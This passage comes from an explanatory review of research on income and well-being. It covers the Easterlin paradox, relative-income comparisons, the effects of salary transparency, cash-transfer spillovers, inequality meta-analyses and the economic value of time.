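Japan used to be the most striking example of the paradox, since its economy grew enormously after 1958 while satisfaction seemed to stay flat. Stevenson and Wolfers had the original questionnaires translated and found that the government had changed the question several times. Until 1963, the top answer was for people who were generally satisfied, though not "innumerably" so. In 1964 it became "Completely satisfied", and the share choosing it fell from 18.3% to 4.4%. In 1970 the question changed from being about life at home to being about life in general. Within each period of unchanged wording, satisfaction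 rose until 1991. Easterlin and O'Connor still count Japan from 1958 to 1987 among the countries where rapid growth brought no gain, but the changes in wording make it a poor example.

The United States is a much better example. Between 1972 and 2006, GDP per person nearly doubled, but happiness fell very slightly. Stevenson and Wolfers's usual slope of 0.4 implies that an extra 10% of Americans should have been "very happy" by 2006. They accept that this didn't happen and call the country an exception that needs explaining. They also say that their estimates over time are imprecise and depend heavily on a few unusual cases, such as South Korea, Ireland and the former communist countries.

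In 2012 Stevenson and Wolfers updated the analysis with the economist Daniel Sacks. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) reports that the three again found a consistent slope between income and well-being across people, across countries and over time. Easterlin and O'Connor reply that the update left out a fifth round of the World Values Survey, which had been available for four years, and split the Eurobarometer data into ten-year periods. Both choices shorten the records, so booms and slumps could have produced the result.

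That complaint about the update is fair, but it may not explain the earlier findings. In 2008 Stevenson and Wolfers averaged the European data over five years and over whole decades, which smooths out much of the effect of a recession. If booms and slumps had produced the link between growth and satisfaction, averaging should have weakened it. Instead, the link became slightly stronger, although the estimate for decades was imprecise.

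There is not enough data to settle whether countries become happier in the long run as they become richer. Economists agree that happiness rises and falls with the economy in the short run, and that decades of growth in the United States brought no measured gain. For the world as a whole, the long-run effect could be anywhere from zero to about as large as the effect of income differences between individuals. The dispute is still about whether the correlation is "too small to matter", as Clark and Senik (2010) described it in *Will GDP Growth Increase Happiness in Developing Countries?*

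### Poor, middling and rich countries

If an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, growth might raise well-being in poor countries even if it no longer does so in rich ones. Oparina and colleagues tested this with Gallup's ladder scores from 2009 to 2019. They compared countries with one another and each country with itself over time. They then measured how much of the link between income and ladder scores remained after allowing for five social conditions: healthy life expectancy, having someone to rely on, freedom to make life choices, generosity and corruption.

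The table gives their estimates in ladder points per unit of log GDP per person. An asterisk marks those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Income level | Between countries | Same, allowing for social conditions | Within countries over time | Same, allowing for social conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.52* | 0.37* | 0.82* | 1.09* |
| Lower-middle | 0.23 | 0.00 | 2.34* | 2.34* |
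| Upper-middle | 0.33* | 0.09 | 0.59* | 0.37* |
| High | 1.14* | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

In low-income countries, higher GDP goes with higher well-being in every comparison. In high-income countries, most of the link disappears once Oparina and colleagues control for social conditions, and growth over time has no significant effect even without this adjustment. Among middle-income countries with the same social conditions, richer ones are no happier than poorer ones, but each country's well-being rises as its GDP grows.

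Growth may still benefit people in rich countries. Oparina and colleagues' estimate of 0.27 is too imprecise to rule out a substantial gain or a substantial loss. Their method also excludes any benefit that comes through the social conditions it holds constant. If a richer country spends its extra tax revenue on hospitals and people live longer in good health, growth has helped them, but an analysis that holds healthy life expectancy constant won't count that benefit. But honest government could also make a country both richer and happier, in which case growth wouldn't have caused the added happiness. The Gallup data can't distinguish between these two cases.

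The figure for lower-middle-income countries is too large to take at face value. It would mean that doubling GDP raises average well-being by 1.6 points, while doubling one person's income is associated with a rise of only 0.28 points. Something other than household income must have been improving in those countries. Eleven years is also short enough for a recovery from recession to look like lasting progress.

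O'Connor argues that longer records show no sign of a stronger effect in poor countries. In Easterlin and O'Connor's Gallup data, the slope was smaller in the 71 less-developed countries than in the developed ones, and neither was statistically significant. By O'Connor's figures, Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled from under $1,000 between 1990 and 2012, yet life satisfaction fell. India's economy grew by about 6% a year over the same period, but life satisfaction stagnated. Indians' average score on Gallup's ladder fell by about 1.3 points between 2006 and 2018, when the economy was growing even faster.

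Other poor countries did much better. In Easterlin and O'Connor's own tables, life satisfaction rose quickly in Pakistan, Peru and Bangladesh, all of which grew by a little over 4% a year. But Pakistan's trend comes from just three surveys, and in the Gallup data Bangladesh's score was flat while GDP grew by 7% a year. There is so little data that it's easy to find a country that supports either side.

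O'Connor also measures something different from Oparina and colleagues. If a poor country's well-being rises in good years and falls in bad ones, Oparina and colleagues will find a positive effect, but O'Connor may still find a flat trend over 25 years. The cash trials make it likely that extra income helps people in poor countries, but they don't show whether the gain lasts for decades or remains when everyone gets richer.

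### Do people's feelings improve too?

Most of this evidence concerns how people judge their lives. Earlier studies of Gallup's data found little or no link between national income and people's feelings, but they relied on yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Fors Connolly and colleagues used the European Social Survey, which asked 177,948 people in 33 countries how often in the past week they had felt happy, enjoyed life, felt sad and felt depressed. The four possible answers ranged from almost never to almost always.

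The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 10. When a country's GDP per person was 10% higher than its own average, this score was about 0.09 points higher and life satisfaction was about 0.12 points higher. The differences between richer and poorer countries were about the same size. Higher GDP went with more good feelings as well as fewer bad ones, so growth may improve how people feel as well as how they rate their lives.

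The survey asked these questions in only four years (2006, 2012, 2014 and 2023), a period that included a financial crisis and a pandemic. Countries hit hard by a recession will have had low GDP and low well-being at the same time. Part of the link may therefore be the short-run one that everyone in the debate expects. In Denmark, Norway and Britain, the link over time was close to zero or negative, which fits the weak results for rich countries elsewhere.

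### Has the scale changed?

Hedonic adaptation is one explanation for a flat trend in reported satisfaction, and it would mean that people are no more satisfied than before. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) explores the alternative, rescaling, in which people are more satisfied but score their lives more strictly than they used to.

The scale can change in two ways. If the best possible life gets better and the worst stays the same, the scale stretches. If it stretches by 10%, a person who once answered 8 now answers 7.3, although she is just as satisfied. If the best and worst possible lives both improve by two points, the scale shifts upwards and she answers 6 instead of 8.

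To measure the change, Prati and Senik use old American surveys that asked people to place both their present lives and their lives five years earlier on the ladder. The average score for present lives rose from 6.58 in 1959 to 6.81 in 1964, an apparent gain of 0.23 points. But people in 1964 placed their lives of five years earlier at only 5.92, so by their 1964 standards they had gained 0.89 points. Prati and Senik subtract 0.12 points for faulty memory, which leaves 0.77. They attribute the difference between 0.77 and 0.23 to rescaling.

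They do this for each five-year period up to 2008 and link the results. If the scale shifted, Americans' satisfaction roughly doubled over the half-century. If it stretched, satisfaction rose about two and a half times, nearly as fast as GDP per person.

The second result is hard to believe because it implies that each step on the ladder stood for 2.42 times as much satisfaction in 2008 as in 1959. An American who gave a rather unhappy answer of 4 in 2008 would have been as satisfied as someone who answered 9.7 in 1959.

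The estimated gain depends heavily on how accurately people remember their past satisfaction. Prati and Senik got the figure of 0.12 by asking 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to recall how they had felt. They assume that people underrate the past by the same amount after five years. To check that the error doesn't grow with time, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their incomes from one and two years before, and found similar errors for both. But people may remember income differently from a feeling. Someone who believes that her life has improved may infer that she was less satisfied in the past, whatever she felt then. If people underrate their lives of five years ago by about 0.7 points, almost all of the gain disappears under the version in which the scale shifts. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6 and still found a rise.

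Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, tested for rescaling without relying on people's memories. If each step on the scale covers more satisfaction than it used to, the same life event should move people's answers by fewer steps. Harrison measured the short-run effects of five major life events in about 650,000 German survey responses from 1991 to 2022. The average effect shrank by about 35% over that period. If the events matter as much as ever, each step now covers about one and a half times as much satisfaction as before (1 ÷ 0.65).

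However, life events may matter less than they used to. Divorce, for example, may hurt less if it carries less stigma than in 1991. Harrison's test also can't detect a shift of the whole scale, because that would leave the effects of life events unchanged.

The war in Ukraine gives a more intuitive reason to suspect rescaling. Ukrainians' average score was about the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite Russia's full-scale invasion. It's easier to believe that Ukrainians had lowered their idea of a good life than that the war had left them as satisfied as before. After correcting for changes in the scale, Prati and Senik find that satisfaction fell substantially. Still, they say that no study has yet separated rescaling from adaptation, and that both may be happening.

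If rescaling is real, the flat American trend is no longer evidence that growth failed to make Americans more satisfied. But rescaling wouldn't by itself refute the paradox, which is about differences between countries. If people everywhere became stricter at the same pace, perhaps because they all saw the same rich lives on television, correcting for that would add about the same amount to every country's trend, and fast-growing countries would still have gained no more than slow-growing ones. The correction would show that faster growth brought larger gains only if people had become stricter faster in the countries that grew faster. That is plausible, because living standards rose more there, but testing it would take decades of remembered scores from many countries, and Prati and Senik have such a record only for the United States.

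### When growth seems to help

Life satisfaction rose in some growing countries and fell in others, so researchers have looked for conditions that explain the difference. Easterlin thought the most important were full employment and a strong safety net. In China, GDP per person rose sharply in the 1990s, but many people lost secure jobs and the benefits that came with them, and life satisfaction fell. It recovered once the government took steps to improve employment and social protection.

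A later study by Easterlin and O'Connor, which Fors Connolly and colleagues summarise, followed ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018. Changes in happiness were related to the generosity of the welfare state but had no significant relation to economic growth. Ten countries is a small sample, and a government needs tax revenue to be generous. But Easterlin and O'Connor point out that countries needn't wait until they are rich to adopt such policies. Germany introduced social insurance in the 1880s, when its GDP per person was below $4,000 in 2011 prices, and Costa Rica adopted similar policies in the 1940s, when its GDP per person was about $3,000.

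This history may also help explain why rich countries are happier today, even if growth didn't make them so. O'Connor describes Easterlin's suggestion that the countries of north-western Europe, which industrialised early, were also the first to protect workers and provide safety nets. If so, those policies would explain why their citizens are happier, and the link between their wealth and happiness would be partly a coincidence. The idea fits Oparina's finding that social conditions account for most of the gap between richer and less rich high-income countries.

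Easterlin and O'Connor also cite Japan, where they say happiness began to improve in the 1990s and 2000s as growth slowed and the safety net expanded. Stevenson and Wolfers report the opposite. In the government's survey, they find that satisfaction fell from 1992 to 2007 as unemployment rose. Japan is therefore weak evidence that safety nets make people happier, though it is fairly good evidence that jobs do. Stevenson and Wolfers estimate that a rise of one percentage point in unemployment went with about the same loss of satisfaction as a 20% fall in GDP per person. On those figures, a government that accepted higher unemployment for slightly faster growth would make people less satisfied.

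Trust and inequality seem to matter too. Mikucka, Sarracino and Dubrow studied 46 countries between 1981 and 2012. In Fors Connolly and colleagues' summary, they found that growth raised life satisfaction outside the former communist countries only when people came to trust one another more and income inequality fell, while in the former communist countries it did so regardless of these conditions. O'Connor describes the condition on inequality more loosely, as stable or falling, and cites another study in which growth brought no gain in happiness when inequality rose. None of these studies shows that the conditions cause the gain; trust, for example, might grow because people are doing well.

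Growth can also change the spread of happiness without changing the average. *The Great Happiness Moderation*, a preliminary paper by Clark, Flèche and Senik (2012), found that happiness had become more equal in most countries whose economies had grown over the previous forty years. Fewer people gave very low or very high scores. Anyone who cares most about relieving misery would call that progress, even where the average stayed flat. But the spread narrowed less where income inequality rose. When a few households take most of the new income, the others gain little from growth and may also feel poorer as the richest pull further ahead.

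## Do other people's gains make a person worse off?

A household that gains nothing while the richest get richer will feel poorer only if it judges its life by what other people have. Economists call this social comparison and usually model it by adding one term to the formula that links income to well-being.

### The relative-income model

The model says that

well-being = a × ln(own income) − b × ln(others' income).

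Here *a* is the well-being a person gains when her own income rises by one log unit and nobody else's changes, and *b* is the well-being she loses when other people's income rises by that much and hers doesn't. "Other people" could mean her colleagues, her neighbours or the whole country, and much of the research is about which group people compare themselves with.

The table shows how a nurse's well-being changes for three values of b when a is 0.4 ladder points, the worldwide figure.

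| | Only her income doubles | Everyone's income doubles | Only other people's incomes double |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | +0.28 | +0.28 | 0 |
| b = a/2 | +0.28 | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| b = a | +0.28 | 0 | −0.28 |

If b is zero, other people's income doesn't affect her well-being. If b is half of a, growth that everyone shares still helps her, but only half as much as a raise she gets alone. If b equals a, only the ratio of her income to other people's matters to her well-being. Shared growth then makes no one better off, and doubling everyone else's pay hurts her as much as halving her own.

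Comparing richer and poorer people in one country can't reveal b, because the first column is the same in every row. National trends depend on a − b, but they are too imprecise to distinguish b = 0 from b = a. Researchers therefore look for cases where a person's own income stays the same while other people's incomes differ, or while the person's knowledge of those incomes changes.

### Richer neighbours

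Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) matched Americans' survey answers to average earnings in their local area. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income, which would put b close to a. Luttmer followed the same people over time and concluded that the result was not due to the kind of people who move to rich areas or to a change in what people mean by "happy".

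The estimate of b may still be too high relative to a. People misreport their own incomes, which lowers the estimate of a, while an average over a whole area contains much less error. Rich areas are also expensive, so a person on $50,000 can buy less there.

*Income and Well-Being* (Yu and Chen, 2016) compared 162 Chinese counties. Within a county, each additional unit of log household income per person was associated with 0.37 points more life satisfaction on a five-point scale. Between counties there was no significant link (−0.14, with a margin of error from −0.37 to 0.09). If the county figure measures the gain from a person's own income minus the loss from other people's, the loss is at least about three-quarters of the gain. But Yu and Chen centred incomes on the average for the whole sample, and in many models of this type the county figure then measures only the effect of other people's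 income. In that case, a figure near zero would mean that other people's income hardly matters. This ambiguity makes the study weaker evidence, despite its 23,000 respondents.

Their result for bad feelings is easier to interpret. People in richer counties reported less depression, nervousness and hopelessness, even though they were no more satisfied. Yu and Chen think this is because hunger, cold and illness hurt people whether or not their neighbours suffer from them too.

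People may also care about their income rank rather than their distance from the average. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, used Gallup data on more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. In 80% of the countries, well-being followed a person's income rank within the nation more closely than it followed either absolute income or how far the person fell short of richer people. Rank and income rise together, so it is hard to tell which matters. But if rank matters, a raise should improve well-being more where incomes are close together, because it moves a person past more people. That would fit the finding of *Inequality and Social Rank* that extra income raises life satisfaction more in more equal countries.

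The difference between rank and average matters a lot for gains at the very top. When a billionaire's fortune doubles, average wealth rises, but nobody else's rank changes.

### Finding out what colleagues earn

In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee*, a Californian newspaper, put the salaries of state employees on a searchable website. For *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) emailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses to tell them about the site, then surveyed all employees there a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19% to almost 50%. At the one campus where the researchers asked, 87% of the new users had looked up people in their own department.

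Nobody's pay had changed, but employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied with their pay and work, by a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who were "very likely" to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, a relative increase of about a fifth. Employees above the median were no more satisfied than before. Most of the harm was to the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and their rank seemed to matter more than the size of the pay gap in dollars.

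The email led only 28% of people to open the site, so the effect on those who did could be up to 3.6 times as large, or 0.36 standard deviations.

Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and the email made people slightly less likely to answer. A second email, about a site that listed only top administrators' pay, reduced responses just as much, so the salaries themselves probably didn't discourage anyone from answering. The bigger limitation is that the survey measured only job satisfaction, a few days after the news. An underpaid employee's anger may fade within months.

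The lopsided result matters because the model assumes that a person gains as much from being ahead as she loses from being behind. In a laboratory experiment with points that were sometimes worth money, the economist John Ifcher and his co-authors also found that people disliked being poorer than others, but found no evidence that they liked being richer. If that holds more widely, comparison lowers total well-being as well as moving it from the low-paid to the high-paid.

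Tax records in Norway had long been public, but in 2001 newspapers put them online, and anyone could look up a neighbour's income in seconds. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that after that, the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians widened by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. There was no similar change in Germany, where tax records stayed private.

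These figures allow a rough estimate of b. The model can be rewritten as

well-being = (a − b) × ln(own income) + b × ln(own income ÷ others' income).

Suppose that before 2001 everyone assumed that other people earned about as much as they did. The second term was then zero, and the happiness gap between rich and poor reflected only a − b. If the website then told everyone the truth, the gap grew to reflect the whole of a. So a = 1.29 × (a − b), which gives

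b = (0.29 / 1.29) × a ≈ 0.22a.

The same calculation for life satisfaction gives 0.17a. The true b is probably higher, because Norwegians already knew something about each other's incomes and not all of them used the site. But some of the effect may have come from having one's own income looked up, rather than from looking up other people's. Neighbours may treat a man differently once they discover that he earns very little. Since 2014, according to the American Economic Association, people have been able to see who searched for their records, which discourages idle snooping.

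### When the neighbours receive a windfall

Kuhn and colleagues studied a Dutch lottery that draws a postcode and pays every ticket holder living there, so people who didn't buy a ticket watch their neighbours get rich. Those people bought more cars but did not become less happy, which suggests that envy of other people's money is not a general rule. Card and colleagues list this result among the evidence against their own view. The study was too small to estimate even the effect on the winners' happiness precisely, so it could have missed a modest loss among neighbours.

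The evidence from Kenya at first looked much worse. GiveDirectly, the charity behind the 12-year payments, gave large sums to some poor households in a village and nothing to others. Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro found that the well-being of households that got nothing fell by about half as much as the recipients' well-being rose. With several neighbours for each recipient, a gift could do more harm than good. The whole decline was in life satisfaction, and other measures of well-being did not show the same fall. The first version appeared in October 2015, the press covered it a day later, and economists were soon arguing over it, as the World Bank's *The unbearable subjectiveness of wellbeing* recounts.

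A much larger Kenyan trial, on which Haushofer also worked, did not find this harm. Nesterak's *What Happens to People and Businesses When Cash Transfers Scale?*, an interview with Haushofer about the results, reports that everyone seemed better off, including people who got no money.

How the charity chose the recipients may explain the difference. In the larger trial, every household that met a poverty test in a selected village got the money. *Spillover Effects of Transfer Programs*, a working paper that draws on many such experiments, finds psychological harm among households that lost a lottery within their own village, but not where a rule decided who was eligible. The harm appears only in the longer term and mainly among the poorest. On average, the transfers hardly changed what non-recipients consumed or owned, so material loss is an unlikely cause.

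The relative-income model has trouble explaining that pattern, because in the model a neighbour's extra $1,000 has the same effect however he got it. A family that gets nothing because of a draw, while an equally poor neighbour gets money, has a grievance that a family above the poverty line doesn't have. The California result may also be partly about fairness, since people in one department often do similar work. So b probably varies, and it seems to be large when people compare themselves with others like them and see no good reason for the gap.

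### When other people's gains are good news

Other people's success can also raise a person's hopes. The economist Albert Hirschman compared this to a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When one lane starts to move, drivers stuck in the other feel better at first because they expect to move soon, but they get angry if they stay stuck.

Card and colleagues tested whether employees treat their colleagues' salaries as a forecast of their own. If they do, a junior employee who discovers that she is near the bottom should take it as good news, while a senior employee who finds himself at the top has no higher salary to look forward to. Card told the radio programme Marketplace in 2010 that they found "absolutely no evidence" of this. But a university with published pay scales may be a poor place to test it, since employees there already have a fair idea of what they will earn in ten years.

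The poor seem more likely to take other people's gains as good news. In Malawi, Ravallion and Lokshin found in 2010 that the poorest 79% of their sample were, if anything, more satisfied when the people around them were better off. Hope is one possible reason, and practical help is another. Where few people can borrow from a bank, they may turn to a richer neighbour after a bad harvest. That neighbour may also hire people or pay for a well that everyone uses.

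In the United States, the effect of other people's incomes seems to depend on how near they live. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) combined Gallup's data with median incomes for postcodes and metropolitan areas. Higher incomes in the immediate neighbourhood went with higher well-being, while higher incomes in the wider region went with lower well-being. Rich neighbours pay for good local parks and schools, but a rich region pushes up the cost of living for everyone in it. This makes Luttmer's result harder to interpret, because his areas were far larger than a street or a postcode, and his estimate mixes envy with the effects of prices and public services.

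### Positional goods

Other people's gains can hurt someone by raising prices, even if she never compares herself with anybody. Some goods are positional, meaning that either their supply is fixed or their value depends on having more or better than others do. A house near the best school in town fits both descriptions. Only so many families can live there, however rich the town becomes.

The economist Robert Frank argues that spending on such goods spreads down the income scale. When the richest people earn more, they build bigger houses. This changes what the people just below them think of as normal, so they spend more too, and so on down to families whose incomes haven't risen. In *Falling Behind* (2007), Frank notes that the median new American house grew from about 1,600 square feet in 1980 to more than 2,100 in 2001, while middle earners' pay rose very little.

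A middle-income family can't easily opt out of competing for housing. Good schools tend to be in expensive districts, so parents who want an average school for their children have to pay roughly the average price for a house. If every family in town spends another $10,000 a year on housing to get into a better school, the same children end up in the same schools. Each family acted sensibly, but each has $10,000 a year less for everything else, and most of that money has gone to whoever owned the houses and land.

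Frank's claim that people bought bigger houses because others did is harder to prove than the trap he describes. Houses could also have got bigger because credit was cheap or because more households had two earners. The car purchases by neighbours of Dutch lottery winners are better evidence that people copy spending, because chance decided who lived next to a winner.

The loss from higher prices alone is easy to estimate. If a family spends 30% of its income on rent and richer newcomers push rents up by a fifth, the family needs 6% more income to live as before. On the worldwide curve, that is a loss of 0.4 × ln(1.06), or about 0.02 points. If rents double, the loss is 0.4 × ln(1.3), or about 0.10 points, as much as some of the monthly payments in the cash trials would be expected to add. Families who own their homes don't pay the higher rents and are richer on paper.

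The usual reply to Frank is that most goods aren't positional. A vaccine protects a child better when every other child has had it too, and a painkiller or a warm bedroom is no less useful because the neighbours have one. A house is only partly positional, since its roof keeps the rain out whatever the house next door is like. Towns can build more homes, although not all of those homes can be near the best school.

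In 1998 Solnick and Hemenway asked people to choose between earning $50,000 where others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income that put them ahead. When asked about holidays, most people chose more weeks for themselves even if others got more still. The choices were hypothetical, and people might choose differently with real money, but they suggest that comparison matters for some things people want and hardly at all for others.

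Poor households spend most of their money on food, fuel and medicine, which are the least positional goods, while rich households spend more on living in desirable areas and on advantages for their children. If this is right, b should be small among the poor and closer to a among the rich. That fits the evidence from Malawi better than the evidence from the University of California, where the lowest-paid employees minded others' higher pay the most.

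### Does inequality itself lower well-being?

The psychologist Nicolas Sommet found that the effect of inequality on happiness was much less reliable than he had expected. Before he studied it, he had been convinced by *The Spirit Level*, in which Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett argued that people are unhappier in unequal societies. The book also influenced governments and election campaigns.

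In November 2025 Sommet and four colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, in *Nature*. *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026), from the LIVES Centre, Sommet's research centre in Lausanne, describes their method. They went through thousands of papers and asked researchers for unpublished results. Their meta-analysis covered 168 studies of 11.4 million people in 38,335 places, from neighbourhoods to whole countries. Three earlier meta-analyses had covered 24, 12 and 9 studies.

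People in more unequal places were no less satisfied or happy, on average, than people in more equal ones. The effect of inequality was also statistically equivalent to zero, meaning it was too small to matter even at the edge of the margin of error.

Mental health looked worse in unequal places at first, but small, noisy studies with large effects were over-represented, as happens when researchers don't publish disappointing results. After the team corrected for this publication bias, the link shrank to essentially zero. The same bias may explain older findings. *The association between income inequality and adult mental health* describes two meta-analyses. In one, which covered 12 studies, people in more unequal populations had a 19% higher risk of depression. The other covered nine studies and found a very small harm of 0.06 standard deviations.

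About 80% of the 168 studies had a high risk of bias, but the better ones gave the same answer, according to the team's own summary, which the economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces. The average also stayed near zero for different designs, outcomes and sizes of area. The researchers tried 1,536 versions of the analysis and repeated it with Gallup data on up to two million people in more than 150 countries. *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness* (Sommet and Elliot, 2022) had already reached the same result with more than 13,000 people.

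The average result has exceptions. People in more unequal places had lower well-being where inflation was high and slightly higher well-being where it was low. In studies of people with lower average incomes, inequality was associated with poorer mental health. Sommet interprets these patterns to mean that inequality makes other troubles worse but isn't a root cause itself. That is plausible for inflation, since a poor family in an unequal country has less to fall back on when food prices jump. But the team could search more than 500 World Bank indicators for such patterns, and some will turn up by chance, so the exceptions are less certain than the average.

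### Why a zero effect doesn't make redistribution pointless

The meta-analysis asks whether a person with a given income is worse off for living among more unequal people. It doesn't ask whether she would be better off with more money. Imagine two towns with an average income of $50,000. In the first, everyone earns exactly that. In the second, half the people earn $25,000 and half earn $75,000. Suppose that inequality as such has no effect, so a person on $25,000 feels the same in either town. Average well-being is still lower in the second town, by

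0.4 × [ln(50,000) − ½ ln(25,000) − ½ ln(75,000)] ≈ 0.06 points,

because the poorer half lose more from having $25,000 less than the richer half gain from having $25,000 more. Diminishing returns work through people's own incomes, which the comparison holds fixed. Kalinowski and Rössler (2026), in *Gender differences in the effects of economic inequality on mental conditions*, show both halves of this in one analysis of 21 studies from rich countries. The odds of poor mental health were about 1.7 times as high in the lowest income groups as in the highest, but the Gini index, the usual measure of inequality, had no overall association with mental health. Few of their studies used the Gini index, so the second result is tentative.

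The zero effect also doesn't rule out that people compare themselves with others. The two towns have the same average income, which is what the relative-income model uses as others' income, so the model predicts no difference between the towns for a person on a given income. The lopsided version, in which people mind those above them and take no comfort from those below, predicts that a wider spread hurts at any given income. The lack of such an effect in 168 studies suggests that the resentment found in California is mostly about a few familiar people, and that few of us feel it towards a whole county or country.

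### Inequality that people see, and wealth that surveys miss

People may also have little idea how unequal their country is. Sánchez-Rodríguez, Górski and colleagues, in *Mind the gap*, asked people in 71 countries how unequal they thought their society was, and their answers predicted well-being better than measured inequality did. People who saw more inequality also reported wider gaps between their actual and ideal levels of happiness, meaning and harmony.

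Part of this link may run in the other direction, since people whose lives are going badly are more likely to see unfairness around them. The experiments in California and the opening of Norway's tax records are better evidence that perceptions matter, because they changed what people knew about incomes without changing the incomes. They also imply that inequality could start to hurt people without growing, if they saw more of it.

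More basically, the data barely capture the wealth of the very rich. A survey of 10,000 people will include, on average, one person from the richest 0.01%, and that person may well not answer. Most measures of inequality also use income, so a founder whose unsold shares gain $10 billion in a year may barely affect the figures. The 168 studies cover inequality among ordinary households in existing societies, so they can't show how people would feel if a few hundred owners held most of a country's wealth.

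## What is an hour worth, and does more free time raise well-being?

Everyone has 24 hours a day, however unequally a country divides its wealth. A billionaire can pay other people to cook, drive and queue for him, but eating a meal or watching a film still takes his own time. The benefit people get from their money depends partly on how much time they have to use it and how they spend that time.

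### What a dinner costs

Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, described a household as a small factory. It combines goods and hours to produce what people want, such as a meal or an evening at the theatre. The full cost of an activity is the price of the goods plus the pay a person gives up by not working during those hours:

cost = price of goods + wage × hours.

Suppose a home-cooked dinner takes €20 of food and two hours. Including lost earnings, it costs €50 for someone who could earn €15 an hour after tax and €140 for someone who could earn €60. Now suppose a delivered dinner is priced at €45 and takes half an hour.

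| Hourly wage | Cooked at home | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| None | €20 | €45 |
| €15 | €50 | €52.50 |
| €60 | €140 | €75 |

The worker on €15 does slightly better by cooking, while the worker on €60 does much better by ordering in. Becker thought this explained why foreigners found Americans wasteful with food but obsessed with punctuality. American wages were high compared with the price of goods, so Americans cooked steaks instead of stews and kept appointments to the minute.

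The first row describes someone on a fixed income who has no paid work to give up, such as a pensioner. Money limits what she can do more than time does. For example, suppose a pensioner and two workers are each awake for 100 hours a week. The workers each work 40 hours, one at €15 an hour and the other at €60, which leaves them €10 and €40 to spend per free hour. The pensioner has €300 a week and 100 free hours, or €3 per free hour. She has time for a long walk or a slow stew, but can't afford many restaurant meals.

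The theory also distinguishes a fixed income from a raise. A worker who earns €15 an hour for 40 hours a week could get another €300 a week from a basic income or from a raise to €22.50 an hour. The raise gives her a reason to keep working, because each hour off costs her €7.50 more in lost pay. The basic income doesn't change how much pay she loses by taking an hour off, so Becker's theory predicts that she will usually work less, as the Americans who received $1,000 a month did.

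The wage is only a rough guide to what an hour is worth. Few employees can sell one more hour whenever they like, and many work more than they would prefer, as Obst (2025) notes in *Keeping Up by Working More*. Becker himself observed that an hour is often worth less in the evenings and at weekends, when many firms are closed. The formula also counts two hours of cooking only as a cost, which is wrong for people who enjoy it.

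### Why high earners feel short of time

In his *Nobel Lecture*, Becker argued that time becomes more valuable as goods become more plentiful, because the day stays the same length. A couple who can afford a boat, a theatre subscription and three foreign holidays may not have time for them all.

Hamermesh and Lee (2005), in *Stressed Out on Four Continents*, used surveys from Australia, Germany, the United States and South Korea to compare adults who spent the same amount of time on paid work and housework. Those in higher-earning households felt more short of time, so longer hours can't be the whole reason why well-paid people feel rushed. The published version (2007) describes the effect of earnings as "not small", particularly in the United States, and calls much of the complaint about lack of time "yuppie kvetch".

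The joke has a serious argument behind it. A lawyer who can earn €60 an hour could work 10 hours a week, earn the same €600 as someone who works 40 hours at €15, and have 30 more free hours. If she works 50 hours because she wants what the money buys, she has chosen to accept feeling rushed. But few law firms offer 10-hour jobs, and she may need the full salary to compete for a house near a good school. Then she might be better off if she and her rivals all worked less. Either way, being short of time seems to cancel some of the benefit of a high income, as Killingsworth's phone surveys suggested.

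### What people pay to save a few minutes

Becker roughly estimated that commuters value an hour at about 40% of their hourly earnings. Since 1997 the US Department of Transportation has valued personal travel time at half of a typical household's hourly earnings, or about $14 an hour in 2020, according to WOSU (2020).

Goldszmidt, List and colleagues (2020), in *The Value of Time in the United States*, had much better data, with more than 14 million observations. They ran two experiments with the taxi app Lyft that randomly varied how long customers waited and how much they paid. By comparing how many customers each extra minute and each extra dollar put off, they worked out how much money a minute was worth. They estimate the value of time at about $19 an hour, which is 75% of the average after-tax wage and roughly equal to the median after-tax wage.

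The average ride in the study cost $13.83 and followed a 3.08-minute wait, according to UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money*. At $19 an hour, that wait was worth about $1. Time was worth 50% more at rush hour than at quieter times, but only 10% more on weekdays than at weekends.

Lyft sponsored the study and employed some of the researchers, though the random variation makes the result hard to slant. A bigger problem is that the experiments measured the value of a few minutes of waiting. Waiting is dull, and a late taxi can make someone miss a train, so people may pay more per hour to avoid it than they would for extra free time. Lyft's customers also include few people who are too poor to take taxis. Finally, the amount people pay for an hour shows how much they want it, which may differ from how much happier it makes them.

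### Higher earners are happier, but not at work

Killingsworth (2025), in *Higher Earners Are Happier, But Not At Work*, used more than 1.8 million phone reports from nearly 30,000 employed Americans to test whether the link between income and happiness depends on what people are doing at the time. Outside work, happiness rose steadily with income. At work it was flat, and for most people it fell slightly as pay rose, Knowledge at Wharton reports.

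Someone who is awake for 112 hours a week and works 40 of them spends 36% of her waking time at work. If a better-paid job raises her hours to 50, the share rises to 45%. Higher earners tend to work longer, so they have less time outside work, which is when money seems to help.

The exception is the top 3% of earners in the study, who made between $200,000 and $600,000 a year. They were happier at work than anyone else, though still less happy there than in their free time. Killingsworth thinks this is because they have more control. For example, a boss can stay at home with a sick child when a new employee can't.

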